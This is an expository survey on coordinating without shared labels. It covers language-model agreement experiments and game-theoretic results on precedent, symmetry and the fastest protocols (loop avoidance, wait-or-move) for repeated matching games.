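Results outside Hanabi are less encouraging. In OvercookedV2, a simulated kitchen, learned symmetries raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81. Forkel and colleagues found that a strong entropy bonus can also prevent agents from learning anything useful in the cooperative game Yokai and in a version of the small signalling game Cat and Dog. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports that in a Card Alignment Game the gap between self-play and cross-play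 remained even with an entropy weight of 100,000. In OvercookedV2 the gap closed only after self-play had become much worse.

### Language models as partners

Language models learn from human writing, so they may find the same names prominent that people do. Copies of one model also share whatever other habits it has. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, adapted the experiment by Mehta and colleagues to compare 301 people with 16 language models. They asked twelve open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants simply had to answer, some had to give the same answer as a partner, and some had to give a different one. Each model answered every question 50 times in each condition. The agreement rate is the chance that two independent respondents give the same answer:

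| | Just answer | Try to match | Try to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| A model and its own copy | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Average over pairs of models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Models matched far more often than people did, even when the partner was a different model. Much of this was habit, since copies of the same model already agreed 58% of the time when they had no reason to. But the models also changed their answers to match. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their answers when they could name any positive number, and 78.8% when they had to match. Mehta and colleagues saw the same switch in people.

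The gap between 58% and 72% probably understates this effect. The prompts that asked models to match or differ also told them to think thoroughly, but the neutral question did not. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the neutral question, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45% among the models they could still test. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy, rather than another language model, raised agreement in the matching task by only 1.7 percentage points.

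Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, used payoff tables instead of open questions. They ran about 53,000 single-round games with 13 models. Each agent knew that the others were running the same model, but the agents could not communicate and had no shared memory. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the labels of the actions so that a preference for the first one listed would not pass for coordination. They scored the average joint payoff $a$ as

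$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a-N}{O-N} & \text{if } a \ge N, \\[2ex] \dfrac{a-N}{N-W} & \text{if } a < N, \end{cases}$$

where $N$ is the payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, $O$ the best possible joint payoff and $W$ the worst. In a matching game with two options that pays 1 or 0, a score of 0 means doing as well as two coin-tossers, and a score of 1 means always matching.

Two commercial models did best in the two-player games. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. Most of the 11 smaller, openly available models made only partial gains. Adding more actions, up to ten per player, made little difference. These scores don't isolate the use of names, because Sinishaw and colleagues chose uneven payoffs to avoid accidental ties, so agents may sometimes have coordinated by choosing the combination with the highest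 payoff.

The smaller models did much worse in teams. Sinishaw and colleagues had four to six agents play in two teams, but left out the two commercial models because of the cost. In team games that rewarded coordination, the best score was 0.13 with two actions per agent. With three actions, Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two models with that score, fell to −0.12.

### When cues compete or names differ

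Looking for an obvious answer can backfire when there are several. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, Claude-4S agreed with its own copy 89% of the time in the neutral condition but only 79% when it was trying to match. Claude-3.5H and Phi-4 also did slightly worse when they tried. This may be because a model has one habitual answer but can identify several that a partner might consider obvious.

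*Theory of Scene* has a similar result. In its tests, two copies of a model have ten steps to take all eight targets, such as coloured balls. In the cooperative version, both agents have to choose the same target at the same step. Agents completed 96.7% of episodes when they took the most useful action, 86.7% when they first tried to predict their partner's choice, and 42.0% when prompted to choose whatever stood out from the rest. The episodes last for several steps, so these are not pure single-round results, but the agents have no history to use on the first step.

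The plain agents' high success rate depended on both agents seeing the targets in the same order. When one agent saw the list in reverse, the plain agents completed no cooperative episodes. *Theory of Scene* describes identical agents as failing both to split up and to converge. The plain agents had these two failures under different conditions, since they converged well with a shared list but failed to converge when their lists differed.

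A common rule for handling names can replace the shared list. *Theory of Scene* proposes a prompt that asks each agent to work out from the scene how the team should divide or share the targets. With this prompt, the agents completed 93.3% of cooperative episodes even when one list was reversed. In the scenario with coloured balls, they often ignored the list order and sorted the colours alphabetically, so both had the same first target.

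Alphabetical order works only if the players use the same words. Suppose two friends are trying to meet at a bank, a church or a station. The bank comes first in English, but the station comes first in German, because *Bahnhof* precedes *Bank* and *Kirche*. If one friend follows the rule in English and the other in German, they go to different places. Ballestero and colleagues avoided this problem in their human experiment by recruiting only fluent English speakers in the United States, reasoning that a shared culture may be crucial for coordination. When the task was to match letters, their models most often chose "e", the most frequent letter in English, which may be less prominent to a partner thinking in another language.

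### When the players need different roles

Some games reward players for making different choices. With two options and no names, this is the same problem as matching, because relabelling one player's options turns one game into the other. Shared names separate the two problems. If both players choose from the same named options with the same probabilities $p_k$, they differ with probability

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

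so the bunching that helps them match now hurts them. They do best by choosing uniformly, which succeeds with probability $1 - 1/m$. Two copies of a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt will match every time and never differ.

When the task was to differ, people gave the same answer only 4% of the time, compared with 27% for a model and its copy. Gemma3-27B and its copy gave the same answer 93% of the time. When Ballestero and colleagues asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time, so a shortage of possible answers does not explain the higher rates. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, also made copies differ more often, but it reduced their success at matching.

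Sinishaw and colleagues found that games requiring different actions were the hardest of their two-player games. Several of the smaller models scored below −0.5. In a game with two options and a payoff of 1 for differing and 0 for matching, a score of −0.5 means the agents differ only a quarter of the time, half as often as they would by choosing at random. The two commercial models did much better than the smaller ones in these games. Size alone doesn't seem to account for the differences, since among the smaller models the larger ones did not consistently do better.

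In the competitive version of the *Theory of Scene* environment, an agent gets a target only if the other agent doesn't choose it too. The plain agents completed 40.7% of these episodes when they saw the same list, and 94.7% when one list was reversed. The difference in order that had ruined their attempts to converge now kept them apart. Randomness is a weaker remedy. Two agents that choose from eight targets with the same probabilities collide at least one time in eight, and the chance of clearing all the targets in four steps without a collision is at most

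$$\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.27.$$

Giving each player a name can remove the collisions if both players use the names in the same way. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help the plain agents once the randomness in their output was off. The *Theory of Scene* prompt adds the missing rule, which is that agents divide the targets and each takes the share that goes with its role. This rule is not enough without the names, since agents with identical descriptions completed 0.7% of episodes, and 11.3% at the highest temperature. With the randomness off, the labels "A0" and "A1" raised the completion rate to 92.7%, and "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%.

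## The case for using precedent over repeated rounds

Labels and common rules help only players who share them when the game begins. Haller and Crawford consider two players who share neither but want the same outcomes. The players repeatedly play the same coordination game and see how each round turned out. Their joint record partly makes up for the missing labels and rules, because "what we both did last time" means the same thing to both of them.

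Play also now continues after the first success. The players collect a payoff in every round, so they have to find a match and then keep it.

### Attainable strategies

A strategy in the repeated game gives the probability of choosing each option after every possible history. Haller and Crawford call a pair of strategies attainable if each player treats options alike when nothing distinguishes them, and both players follow the same strategy when nothing distinguishes their positions. An attainable pair is close to a structural protocol that takes the history into account.

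Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2010), in *Symmetric players in repeated games*, defend the second condition, which may look too strict when the players need to do different things. They imagine public advice that one player should choose A and the other B. If everyone knows that one player is a man and the other a woman, the advice can assign A to the woman and B to the man. Without a difference like this, neither player knows which half of the advice to follow. Advice that both can follow has to be a single strategy, although that strategy can include randomising and then acting on whatever difference results.

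Haller and Crawford assume that the players choose an attainable pair with the highest discounted payoff,

$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta^{\,t-1}\,\mathbb{E}[u_t],$$

where $u_t$ is the payoff in round $t$. The discount factor $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures patience: a payoff in the next round is worth $\delta$ times the same payoff now. The factor $1-\delta$ only sets the scale, so that a payoff of 1 in every round has a total value of 1.

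### A first success as a precedent

On the pavement, the best attainable plan is to toss a coin until the walkers get past each other, and for each walker to repeat the successful step at every later meeting. Neither of them needs a word for "left" to do this. Suppose more generally that players succeed with probability $q$ in each round until their first success, and always succeed after that. The value $V$ of this plan satisfies $V = q + (1-q)\,\delta V$, so

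$$V = \frac{q}{1-\delta(1-q)}.$$

With $q = 1/2$ this is $1/(2-\delta)$, or about 0.91 if $\delta = 0.9$. Walkers who ignored the record and kept tossing coins would get 0.5.

In $CM_3$, a failure is as useful as a success from the second round on, because the friends can go to the untried place if they missed each other and return to the same place if they met. This plan has a value of $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23\delta$, or about 0.93 if $\delta = 0.9$. Whenever $\delta$ is above $1/2$, the friends do better with three meeting places than with two, even though they are less likely to meet in the first round. Less patient players prefer two places for the better odds in the first round.

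Precedent can also make it worthwhile to turn down a safe option. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics describe a single-round game with four objects, in which two players earn \$12 each if they match on any of the first three and a different amount, $x$, if they match on the fourth. The fourth object stands out by its payoff. Picking at random among the first three earns \$4 on average, so the players should take the fourth if $x$ is above 4. But if they play repeatedly with $\delta = 0.9$, picking among the first three is worth $12 \times 0.933$, or \$11.20 per round. The players should now take the fourth object only if $x$ is above 11.20, because gambling in round one guarantees them \$12 in every later round.

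A success can distinguish the players as well as the options. Kuzmics and colleagues study games in which $n$ players have to take $n$ different actions, like team members who each need a separate job. The players begin by choosing at random, and they all pick different jobs with probability $n!/n^n$, which is $2/9$ for three players. Once that happens, the players are no longer interchangeable, because each has a different job, and each can keep it. By the formula above, three players obtain 74% of what they would have had with jobs fixed from the start if $\delta = 0.9$, and 97% if $\delta = 0.99$, so sufficiently patient players lose almost nothing by starting out alike.

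Crawford, in *Theory and experiment in the analysis of strategic interaction*, calls a principle inductive if it predicts behaviour directly from behaviour in analogous games. Following precedent is inductive, while the symmetry principles of Goranko and colleagues are deductive. Crawford observes that inductive principles often matter in experiments, partly because people find a direct analogy more convincing than an abstract argument. This favours precedent as a description of human players, whether or not it is optimal.

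After the walkers pass each other successfully on the pavement, they can keep succeeding either by repeating their choices or by both switching sides every time, as in the two-lever game of Treutlein and colleagues. Haller and Crawford accept either plan, while Goyal and Janssen object that the two walkers may have different plans in mind. This ambiguity disappears with three meeting places. If the friends meet at $a$, places $b$ and $c$ are still interchangeable, so returning to $a$ is the only choice sure to bring them together again.

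### Why neither player gains by deviating

An optimal pair of attainable strategies is the best the two players can do jointly under a restriction. This does not guarantee that each player would want to stick to it, since one might gain by dropping the restriction alone. Haller and Crawford show that optimal play is nevertheless consistent with subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies form an equilibrium from the start of the game and from every later point, including points they would reach only by mistake.

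The reason lies in the identical payoffs. Let $U$ be the value of the optimal pair, and suppose that one player could raise it to $U'$ by changing strategy alone. If the new strategy favours some options over equivalent ones, the player can apply a randomly chosen renaming to it first. This costs nothing, because the partner treats equivalent options alike. If the players are interchangeable, the partner could make the same change and also reach $U'$. Now let each player adopt the new strategy with a small probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the other. The pair's value becomes

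$$(1-\varepsilon)^2\,U + 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,U' + \varepsilon^2\,U'',$$

where $U''$ is the value if both change at once. For small enough $\varepsilon$ the last term hardly matters, and the total is above $U$. But the players have treated equivalent options alike and followed the same strategy throughout, so this pair is attainable too, and $U$ was not the best attainable value after all. The same argument applies after any history, using whatever symmetries are left at that point.

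Subgame-perfect equilibrium alone does not imply that players will use precedent. Two walkers who meet repeatedly on a pavement would also be in equilibrium if they chose sides by coin toss every time, since neither gains from following precedent if the other ignores it. The case for precedent also requires assuming that the players will aim for the best attainable pair of strategies.

Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics explain why more history makes such an assumption more necessary. They treat the record as a set of labels that accumulate on the options. An equilibrium that treats equivalent options alike still does so after a new label is added, and the label may permit other equilibria that do too. The set of candidates can therefore grow with every round, and the players need a rule for choosing among them. Haller and Crawford use efficiency, choosing the candidate with the highest payoff.

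### Staying at home to create a precedent

Haller and Crawford also found games in which optimal players sometimes choose a dominated option in the early rounds, hoping to create a useful precedent. Suppose two friends want to have lunch together every day at one of four equally good cafés, and each evening both learn what the other did. Each can also stay at home, but then they never meet, so every café weakly dominates staying at home. As before, $\delta = 0.9$.

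If both always go out, they meet on the first day with probability $1/4$. If they miss each other, the cafés fall into two pairs, the visited and the unvisited. Within each pair nothing singles out one café, so from then on the friends can do no better than even odds each day until they meet. The value of always going out is

$$\frac14 + \frac34\,\delta\cdot\frac{1}{2-\delta} \approx 0.864.$$

Suppose that on the first day one friend goes to a café and the other stays at home. They miss lunch, but exactly one café now has a visitor on record, which distinguishes it from the other three. Both can go there the next day and every day after that. This outcome is worth $\delta = 0.9$, which is more than 0.864, so a friend who is sure that the other will go out should stay at home.

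If both reason like this, they learn nothing and have to start again. Let each stay at home with probability $h$ as long as nothing distinguishes the cafés:

| First day | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go out | $(1-h)^2$ | 0.864 |
| One goes out | $2h(1-h)$ | 0.9 |
| Both stay at home | $h^2$ | $0.9V$ |

The overall value $V$, the average of the last column, is highest at $h \approx 0.24$, where $V \approx 0.872$. The friends' chance of meeting on the first day drops from 25% to about 14%, but later gains more than offset this loss. At this value of $h$, going out and staying at home are equally good for each friend, as they must be in an equilibrium where both friends sometimes go out and sometimes stay at home.

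Staying at home is useful here for any $\delta$ above $1/2$. It is never useful with only two or three cafés, because going out is then worth more than a guaranteed meeting the next day.

The gain in this example is only about 1%, and the friends would have to work out the same odds independently, so people seem unlikely to do this at lunchtime. In the laboratory, *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) found that players did not reliably use the optimal strategy even when there was only one. It reports evidence of optimal learning when the experiment limited both the mental demands on the players and the information they received, but complex tasks and irrelevant information could interfere.

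### Symmetries of the whole game

All of this depends on correctly identifying which options are interchangeable. Haller and Crawford compare a player's options in pairs. Two options count as symmetric if reordering the partner's options can make their rows in the payoff table identical. The reordering may exchange only options that are themselves symmetric. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics show that this test can miss differences visible in the whole table.

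The following game is a small example of the problem. Each option wins with exactly two of the partner's options:

| | $a_2$ | $b_2$ | $c_2$ | $d_2$ | $e_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $b_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $d_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $e_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Any two rows match after a reordering of the columns, and any two columns match after a reordering of the rows, so all five options are symmetric under the pairwise test. Players who rely on this test choose at random and win two times in five. But $a_1$ and $b_1$ win with the same two options, and no other two rows share both of their winning options. No renaming of the whole game can turn $a_1$ into $c_1$, because the reordering that matches these two rows leaves the rest of the table mismatched. Players who notice this can each pick either of their first two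 options and always win.

Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics show this with a game that has six options per player and several different payoffs. Under pairwise symmetry, the best recommendation is for each player to randomise over three options, which gives an average payoff of 1. Under global symmetry, the kind that renamings capture, one combination with a payoff of 4 is unique, so the players can choose it straight away.

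Global symmetry can also reveal that options are more alike than they seem. In another of their games, the third of three players decides which of the other two earns a payoff for matching and which earns one for differing. The third player's payoff depends only on whether the other two match. This player's two options look different if the other two players stay in place, but swapping those players along with the options leaves the game unchanged. The symmetries of players and options therefore have to be worked out together.

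The pairwise and global tests give the same result for choice matching games, so the correction does not change Haller and Crawford's main results. It matters for coordination games with less regular payoffs.

### Sharing part of a language

Players with no common language are an extreme case. Two people may lack names for a set of places and still agree on which are close together. Blume (1998), in *Coordination and Learning with a Partial Language*, argues that language is bound to be incomplete in a rich and changing environment, and that this encourages people to rely on its structure. Such structure can help them say new things even if it does not let them single out any option at first. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics explain that, in the theory of symmetry, a partial language corresponds to a set of permitted relabellings, and that the more language the players share, the fewer relabellings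 remain.

Suppose two friends are trying to meet at one of five identical huts around a lake. If they share no language for the huts, all 120 ways of relabelling them are possible, and the game is $CM_5$. If they agree on which huts are neighbours, only 10 relabellings remain: the five rotations and five reflections of the circle. In the first round they still meet with probability only $1/5$, because a rotation can carry any hut to any other.

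The benefit comes after a failed first round, because exactly one hut on the circle is equally far from the two the friends chose. If they chose neighbouring huts, it is the hut on the opposite shore. Otherwise, it is the single hut between them. Each of the other huts has a mirror image that the friends could confuse it with, because their own positions are interchangeable. Both can therefore go to the equidistant hut and be certain to meet in the second round. In $CM_5$, without the lake, no structural protocol gives them better than even odds in that round.

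With six huts, knowing which huts are neighbours is sometimes not enough. If the friends went to adjacent huts, no hut is equally far from both, and they are back to even odds of meeting. If they also agree on which way round the lake is clockwise, they can meet at whichever of the two huts comes directly after the other in that direction. But if they went to huts on opposite shores, a half-turn of the lake swaps the two, so agreeing on a direction doesn't help them choose the same one.

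## How fast two agents can coordinate by using history

Haller and Crawford's players earn a payoff in every round, so patient players lose little if their first few attempts fail. Players who only need to succeed once care about how soon they do it. For choice matching games, Kuusisto and Rönnholm found the shortest possible expected and guaranteed times for two such players to coordinate, for every number of options. Both players see every past choice and follow the same structural protocol, and play stops at their first match. *Optimal protocols for the most difficult repeated coordination games* (2020) gives the full proofs.

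Every structural protocol picks at random in the first round of $CM_m$ and succeeds with probability $1/m$, so the players have nothing to decide until after the first mismatch. By then each player has tried a different option, and $m-2$ options remain untried. The players can move on to the untried options or keep to the two they have tried.

### Moving on to untried options

In $CM_3$, the untried place is the only safe choice after a mismatch. If both friends go there, they meet in an expected $5/3$ rounds and are guaranteed to meet within 2. Any other structural protocol does worse on both measures because it risks a second mismatch.

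Kuusisto and Rönnholm's loop avoidance protocol extends this reasoning to more options. A failed round is useful only if it lets the players distinguish choices they couldn't distinguish before. Otherwise they face the same situation again, and this loop could continue forever. Under loop avoidance, a player rules out a choice if some choice by the partner would make the round fail and leave all the structural equivalences unchanged. The player then picks at random from the remaining choices, or from all the original choices if none remain.

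In $CM_5$, with options $a$ to $e$, the protocol works as follows:

1. The players pick at random from all five options and match with probability $1/5$. Suppose that they fail because the first player picks $a$ and the second picks $b$.
2. The first player's $a$ is now equivalent to the second player's $b$, since each is the player's own earlier choice. If both repeat these choices, they fail again and learn nothing. The same happens if each switches to the other's earlier choice. Both players therefore rule out $a$ and $b$ and pick at random from the other three, which gives them a $1/3$ chance of matching. Suppose that they fail again, with $c$ and $d$.
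3. The same reasoning now rules out $c$ and $d$. Both players pick $e$ and match.

The chance that the first match comes in a given round is the chance of reaching that round times the chance of matching in it:

| Round | Options each player still considers | Chance that the first match comes in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $\frac15$ |
| 2 | 3 | $\frac45\cdot\frac13=\frac{4}{15}$ |
| 3 | 1 | $\frac45\cdot\frac23=\frac{8}{15}$ |

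The players are more likely than not to need all three rounds, and their expected time is

$$1\cdot\frac15+2\cdot\frac4{15}+3\cdot\frac8{15}=\frac73.$$

For any odd $m$, each failed round uses up two options, until a single untried option is left. Success is then certain by round $\lceil m/2\rceil$, which is $m/2$ rounded up. The expected time is also easy to find. After a first mismatch the players behave as if they were starting afresh with $m-2$ options, so their expected time $L_m$ satisfies

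$$L_m = 1+\frac{m-1}{m}\,L_{m-2}, \qquad L_1=1,$$

and the solution is $L_m=(m+2)/3$. This gives $5/3$ rounds for three options, $7/3$ for five and 3 for seven. It keeps growing at the same rate, so with 1,001 options the players need about 334 rounds on average and 501 in the worst case.

### Keeping to the two tried options

If two friends trying to meet have gone to different places out of a possible 1,001, it makes more sense for each to stay put or go where the other was than to try one of the remaining 999. Kuusisto and Rönnholm call this the wait-or-move protocol. Both players choose at random in the first round. In every later round, each picks their own first choice or their partner's first choice, with equal probability.

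After the first mismatch, the players match as soon as one of them waits and the other moves. This has a probability of $1/2$ in every round, whatever happened in the rounds before. The players have in effect turned $CM_m$ into the pavement game, which takes two rounds on average. Their total expected time is therefore

$$1+\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\cdot 2 \;=\; 3-\frac2m.$$

As on the pavement, equal probabilities give the players their best chance of matching.

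The number of options hardly matters under this protocol. The expected time is 2.8 rounds with ten options and just under 3 with a thousand. The chance that the players are still mismatched after $k$ rounds is

$$\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\frac{1}{2^{\,k-1}},$$

which is below 1 in 500 after ten rounds. But it never reaches zero, so the guaranteed time is infinite.

Wait-or-move also works in two-player win-lose games with other patterns of winning pairs. A player who moves picks an option that wins with the partner's first choice. The players win if one waits and the other moves, so their chance of winning in each round after the first is at least $1/2$. If random first choices win with probability $r$, the expected time is at most $3-2r$ rounds. Two players who see each other's choices can therefore win any such game in fewer than three rounds on average, as long as every option wins with at least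 one of the partner's options.

### Why an even number of options rules out a guarantee

No structural protocol can guarantee success in $CM_m$ if $m$ is even. A guarantee must hold even when the players are as unlucky as their protocol allows. A structural protocol gives equivalent choices the same probability, so if the first player might make some choice, the second player might make any of their own equivalent choices.

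Suppose that the players mismatch in round one with $a$ and $b$. Exchanging the players, and $a$ with $b$, leaves the history as it was. In the next round, the first player can do one of two things:

- *Pick a tried option.* If the first player picks $a$, the second might pick $b$, which is the equivalent choice. If the first player picks $b$, the second might pick $a$. They fail, and the exchange still leaves the history as it was.
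- *Pick an untried option.* The number of untried options is even, so if there are any, there are at least two, and nothing tells them apart. The second player might pick a different one. They fail, and the two options they have just tried form another pair like $a$ and $b$.

In both cases the tried options are still in pairs and the number of untried options is still even, so the same argument applies to the next round. The players might therefore fail in every round, however many they play.

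If $m$ is odd, the number of untried options stays odd, so the players can keep failing this way only until a single untried option is left. A failed round uses up at most two options, so unlucky players need $(m-1)/2$ failures to reach that point, and no protocol can guarantee success before the following round. If a protocol ever lets the players return to a tried option, they might pick an equivalent pair and waste the round. Loop avoidance is therefore the only protocol that achieves the shortest guaranteed time.

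### The fastest protocol for each number of options

Loop avoidance is also the fastest protocol on average for three and five options, but wait-or-move overtakes it after that:

| Options | Shortest expected time | Protocols with this expected time | Shortest guaranteed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Wait-or-move | ∞ |
| 3 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | Loop avoidance | 2 |
| 4 | 5/2 = 2.50 | Wait-or-move and infinitely many others | ∞ |
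| 5 | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 | Loop avoidance | 3 |
| 6 | 8/3 ≈ 2.67 | Wait-or-move | ∞ |
| 7 | 19/7 ≈ 2.71 | Wait-or-move | 4 |

For more than seven options, the shortest expected time is still $3-2/m$. The shortest guaranteed time is $\lceil m/2\rceil$ for odd $m$ and infinite for even $m$. (The general row of Kuusisto and Rönnholm's summary table lists $k$ rounds for $2k+1$ options, which appears to be a misprint for $k+1$, the value that agrees with their proofs and their entries for three, five and seven options.) An extra option can make the game easier. For example, three options are easier than two by both measures, and five are easier than four.

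The expected time remaining after the first mismatch explains roughly where the faster strategy changes. Wait-or-move takes two more rounds on average for any $m$. Loop avoidance leaves the players with $m-2$ fresh options, which take $L_{m-2}=m/3$ rounds on average. So for odd $m$, loop avoidance is faster if $m$ is below 6.

This comparison leaves out protocols that mix the two approaches, which Kuusisto and Rönnholm cover with a formula they label (E). After the players' first mismatch, $n=m-2$ options remain untried. Each player then picks one of the two tried options with probability $p$, choosing evenly between them, and otherwise picks an untried option at random. Let $E_1$ be the expected number of further rounds if both pick tried options and fail to match, and $E_2$ the expected number if both pick untried options and fail to match.

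| What the players pick | Probability | Expected rounds, including this one |
|---|---|---|
| Both a tried option | $p^2$ | $1+\frac12E_1$ |
| One tried, one untried | $2p(1-p)$ | $2$ |
| Both an untried option | $(1-p)^2$ | $1+\frac{n-1}{n}E_2$ |

In the middle row the players cannot match in this round, but only one of them has picked something new. Both can go to that option in the next round. Multiplying each probability by its expected time and adding up gives formula (E):

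$$E=p^2\Big(1+\frac{E_1}{2}\Big)+4p(1-p)+(1-p)^2\Big(1+\frac{n-1}{n}E_2\Big).$$

If the players fail with tried options, nothing has changed, and they can still use wait-or-move from there. So take $E_1=2$, and write $B=1+\frac{n-1}{n}E_2$ for the expected time if both are sure to pick an untried option. The formula then reduces to

$$E=2+(B-2)(1-p)^2.$$

The best $p$ depends only on whether $B$ is above or below 2.

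With five options, three are untried. If the players miss each other among these, one untried option is left, and they match there in the next round. So $E_2=1$ and $B=5/3$. Since $B$ is below 2, the players should always pick an untried option, which is loop avoidance. The answer is the same with $E_1=5/3$, the best value they can achieve.

With four options, two remain untried. If the players miss each other among these, they have tried all four, in two pairs. From then on, if they pick from the same pair, they have an even chance of matching, and if they pick from different pairs, they fail but can match in the next round. Both cases take two rounds on average, so $E_2=2$ and $B=2$. The last term disappears, so the players need $5/2$ rounds on average for every $p$, whether they explore, stay put or mix the two.

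With six or more options, at least two are still untried after the players have missed each other among the untried ones. No option is structurally unique at that point, so the players could confuse each option with at least one other and have at most an even chance of matching in the next round. $E_2$ is therefore at least $3/2$, the value it would have if they were certain to match in the round after that. So $B$ is at least $1+\frac34\cdot\frac32=17/8$, which is above 2, and the players should always pick a tried option, as in wait-or-move.

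For six or more options, it remains to rule out that $E_1$ could be below 2. Let $V$ be the shortest expected time after the first mismatch, and suppose that $V$ is below 2. Then $E_1$ is at least $V$, and since $B$ is above 2, formula (E) gives at least

$$2-p^2\Big(1-\frac V2\Big)\;\ge\;1+\frac V2$$

for every $p$. So $V$ would have to be at least $1+V/2$, which is impossible for a number below 2.

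According to Kuusisto and Rönnholm, Haller and Crawford had already identified the best ways to play with two and three options, although in a setting where payoffs accumulate. Haller and Crawford also observed, without proving it, that a plan much like wait-or-move is best with six options. The hard part of a proof is showing that the players cannot gain by deliberately making themselves distinguishable, as they do in the middle row of the table.

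The five-option case also shows that maximising the chance of success in the next round can be a mistake. After the first mismatch, wait-or-move has a $1/2$ chance of succeeding immediately, and loop avoidance only $1/3$. But if loop avoidance fails, it is certain to succeed one round later, whereas wait-or-move still has only a $1/2$ chance. On average, loop avoidance takes $5/3$ further rounds to succeed and wait-or-move takes 2.

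Under either protocol, the players make the same kind of choice in every round, so they never become distinguishable. They therefore avoid histories like the one in $CM_5$ with three structurally unique options, where they needed a convention to pick one. The protocol with the shortest expected time is also unique, except when there are four options. Kuusisto and Rönnholm take this uniqueness as a reason for rational players to adopt that protocol without prior agreement.

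### Average speed or certainty

From seven options on, players with an odd number of options cannot have both the shortest expected time and a guarantee. With seven options, the chances of having matched by the end of each round are:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop avoidance | 14% | 31% | 54% | 100% |
| Wait-or-move | 14% | 57% | 79% | 89% |

Wait-or-move is much more likely to have succeeded after two or three rounds, but about one pair in nine is still mismatched by the round when loop avoidance is certain to have finished. The expected times are close, at 2.71 rounds for wait-or-move and 3 for loop avoidance. Kuusisto and Rönnholm suggest that loop avoidance may be the more balanced option here, and that wait-or-move makes more sense when the number of choices is very large. With 1,001 choices, a guarantee of success by round 501 adds little, since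 the chance that wait-or-move takes longer than that is less than 1 in $2^{500}$. If $m$ is even and above 2, wait-or-move is the better choice, because loop avoidance guarantees nothing and is also slower on average.

### The hardest two-player games

Kuusisto and Rönnholm also asked how long the best protocol can take in any two-player win-lose game of a given size, where the size $m$ is the number of options of the player who has more. They assume that every option wins with at least one of the partner's options. The longest expected times under optimal play are:

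| Size | Longest optimal expected time | Game that takes this long |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $\frac12\big(1+\sqrt{4+\sqrt{17}}\big)\approx 1.925$ | A mirrored game, described below |
| 5 | $7/3$ | $CM_5$ |
| Any other $m$ | $3-2/m$ | $CM_m$ |

For most sizes, the proof needs only wait-or-move. Every option belongs to a winning pair, so a game of size $m$ has at least $m$ winning pairs. Random first choices are least likely to win in $CM_m$. In every other game of size $m$, they win with a probability $r$ above $1/m$, so wait-or-move takes at most $3-2r$ rounds, which is less than $3-2/m$. This is enough for the proof if $3-2/m$ is the best that players can do in $CM_m$. With three or five options they can do better, so Kuusisto and Rönnholm had to check the games of those sizes case by case.

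For size 5, $CM_5$ still came out as the hardest game. For size 3, the hardest is the mirrored game that defeated players who counted winning matches in a single round:

| | $a_2$ | $b_2$ | $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $b_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $c_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each player has a broad option, $a$, and two narrow options, $b$ and $c$. They win if exactly one of them picks $a$, so $a$ wins with two of the partner's options, while $b$ and $c$ each win with one. Players who toss a coin between broad and narrow in every round need two rounds on average to win.

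The players can do slightly better by using the history. If both pick the broad option, they fail and learn nothing. If both pick a narrow option, they also fail, but each player's used narrow option now differs from the unused one. If both later pick narrow options again, and one player picks a used option while the other picks an unused one, the players themselves become distinguishable. Every choice is then structurally unique, so they can be sure to win in the next round. Failing with narrow options is therefore more useful, and the players should lean towards them.

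Let $X$ be the shortest expected time at the start, and $Y$ the shortest expected time once both have failed with narrow options. If each player picks a narrow option with probability $q$ in the first round, then

$$X=(1-q)^2(1+X)+2q(1-q)+q^2(1+Y).$$

The best value is $q=X/(X+Y)$, which reduces the equation to $X^2=X+Y$. A similar calculation for the later stage gives $2Y^2=3Y+1$, so $Y\approx1.78$ and $X\approx1.925$. The players should pick a narrow option with probability 0.52 in the first round, and with probability 0.56 after both have picked narrow options and failed to coordinate. As in $CM_5$, they accept a slightly lower chance of coordinating in the current round for a better position later. This saves less than a tenth of a round compared with coin tossing, while the best protocol for $CM_3$ needs only 1.67 rounds.

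These results cover two players, and Kuusisto and Rönnholm have not determined how the optimal times depend on the exact pattern of winning pairs.

### How much the visible record helps

Both protocols require each agent to see what its partner chose. Symmetric rendezvous search is the same matching task for players who learn only whether they have met. For players who have just missed each other with three places to choose from, *The optimal strategy for symmetric rendezvous search on K3* (2009) shows that the best strategy takes $5/2$ more rounds on average, compared with one round when they can see each other's past choices.

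For four and five places, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2026), in *Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations*, improve slightly on a strategy that dates from 1990. Counting the first round as round 1, the expected times compare as follows:

| Options | Partner's choices visible | Partner's choices hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 3.57 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 4.38 |
| Large $m$ | just under 3 | about $0.829m$ |

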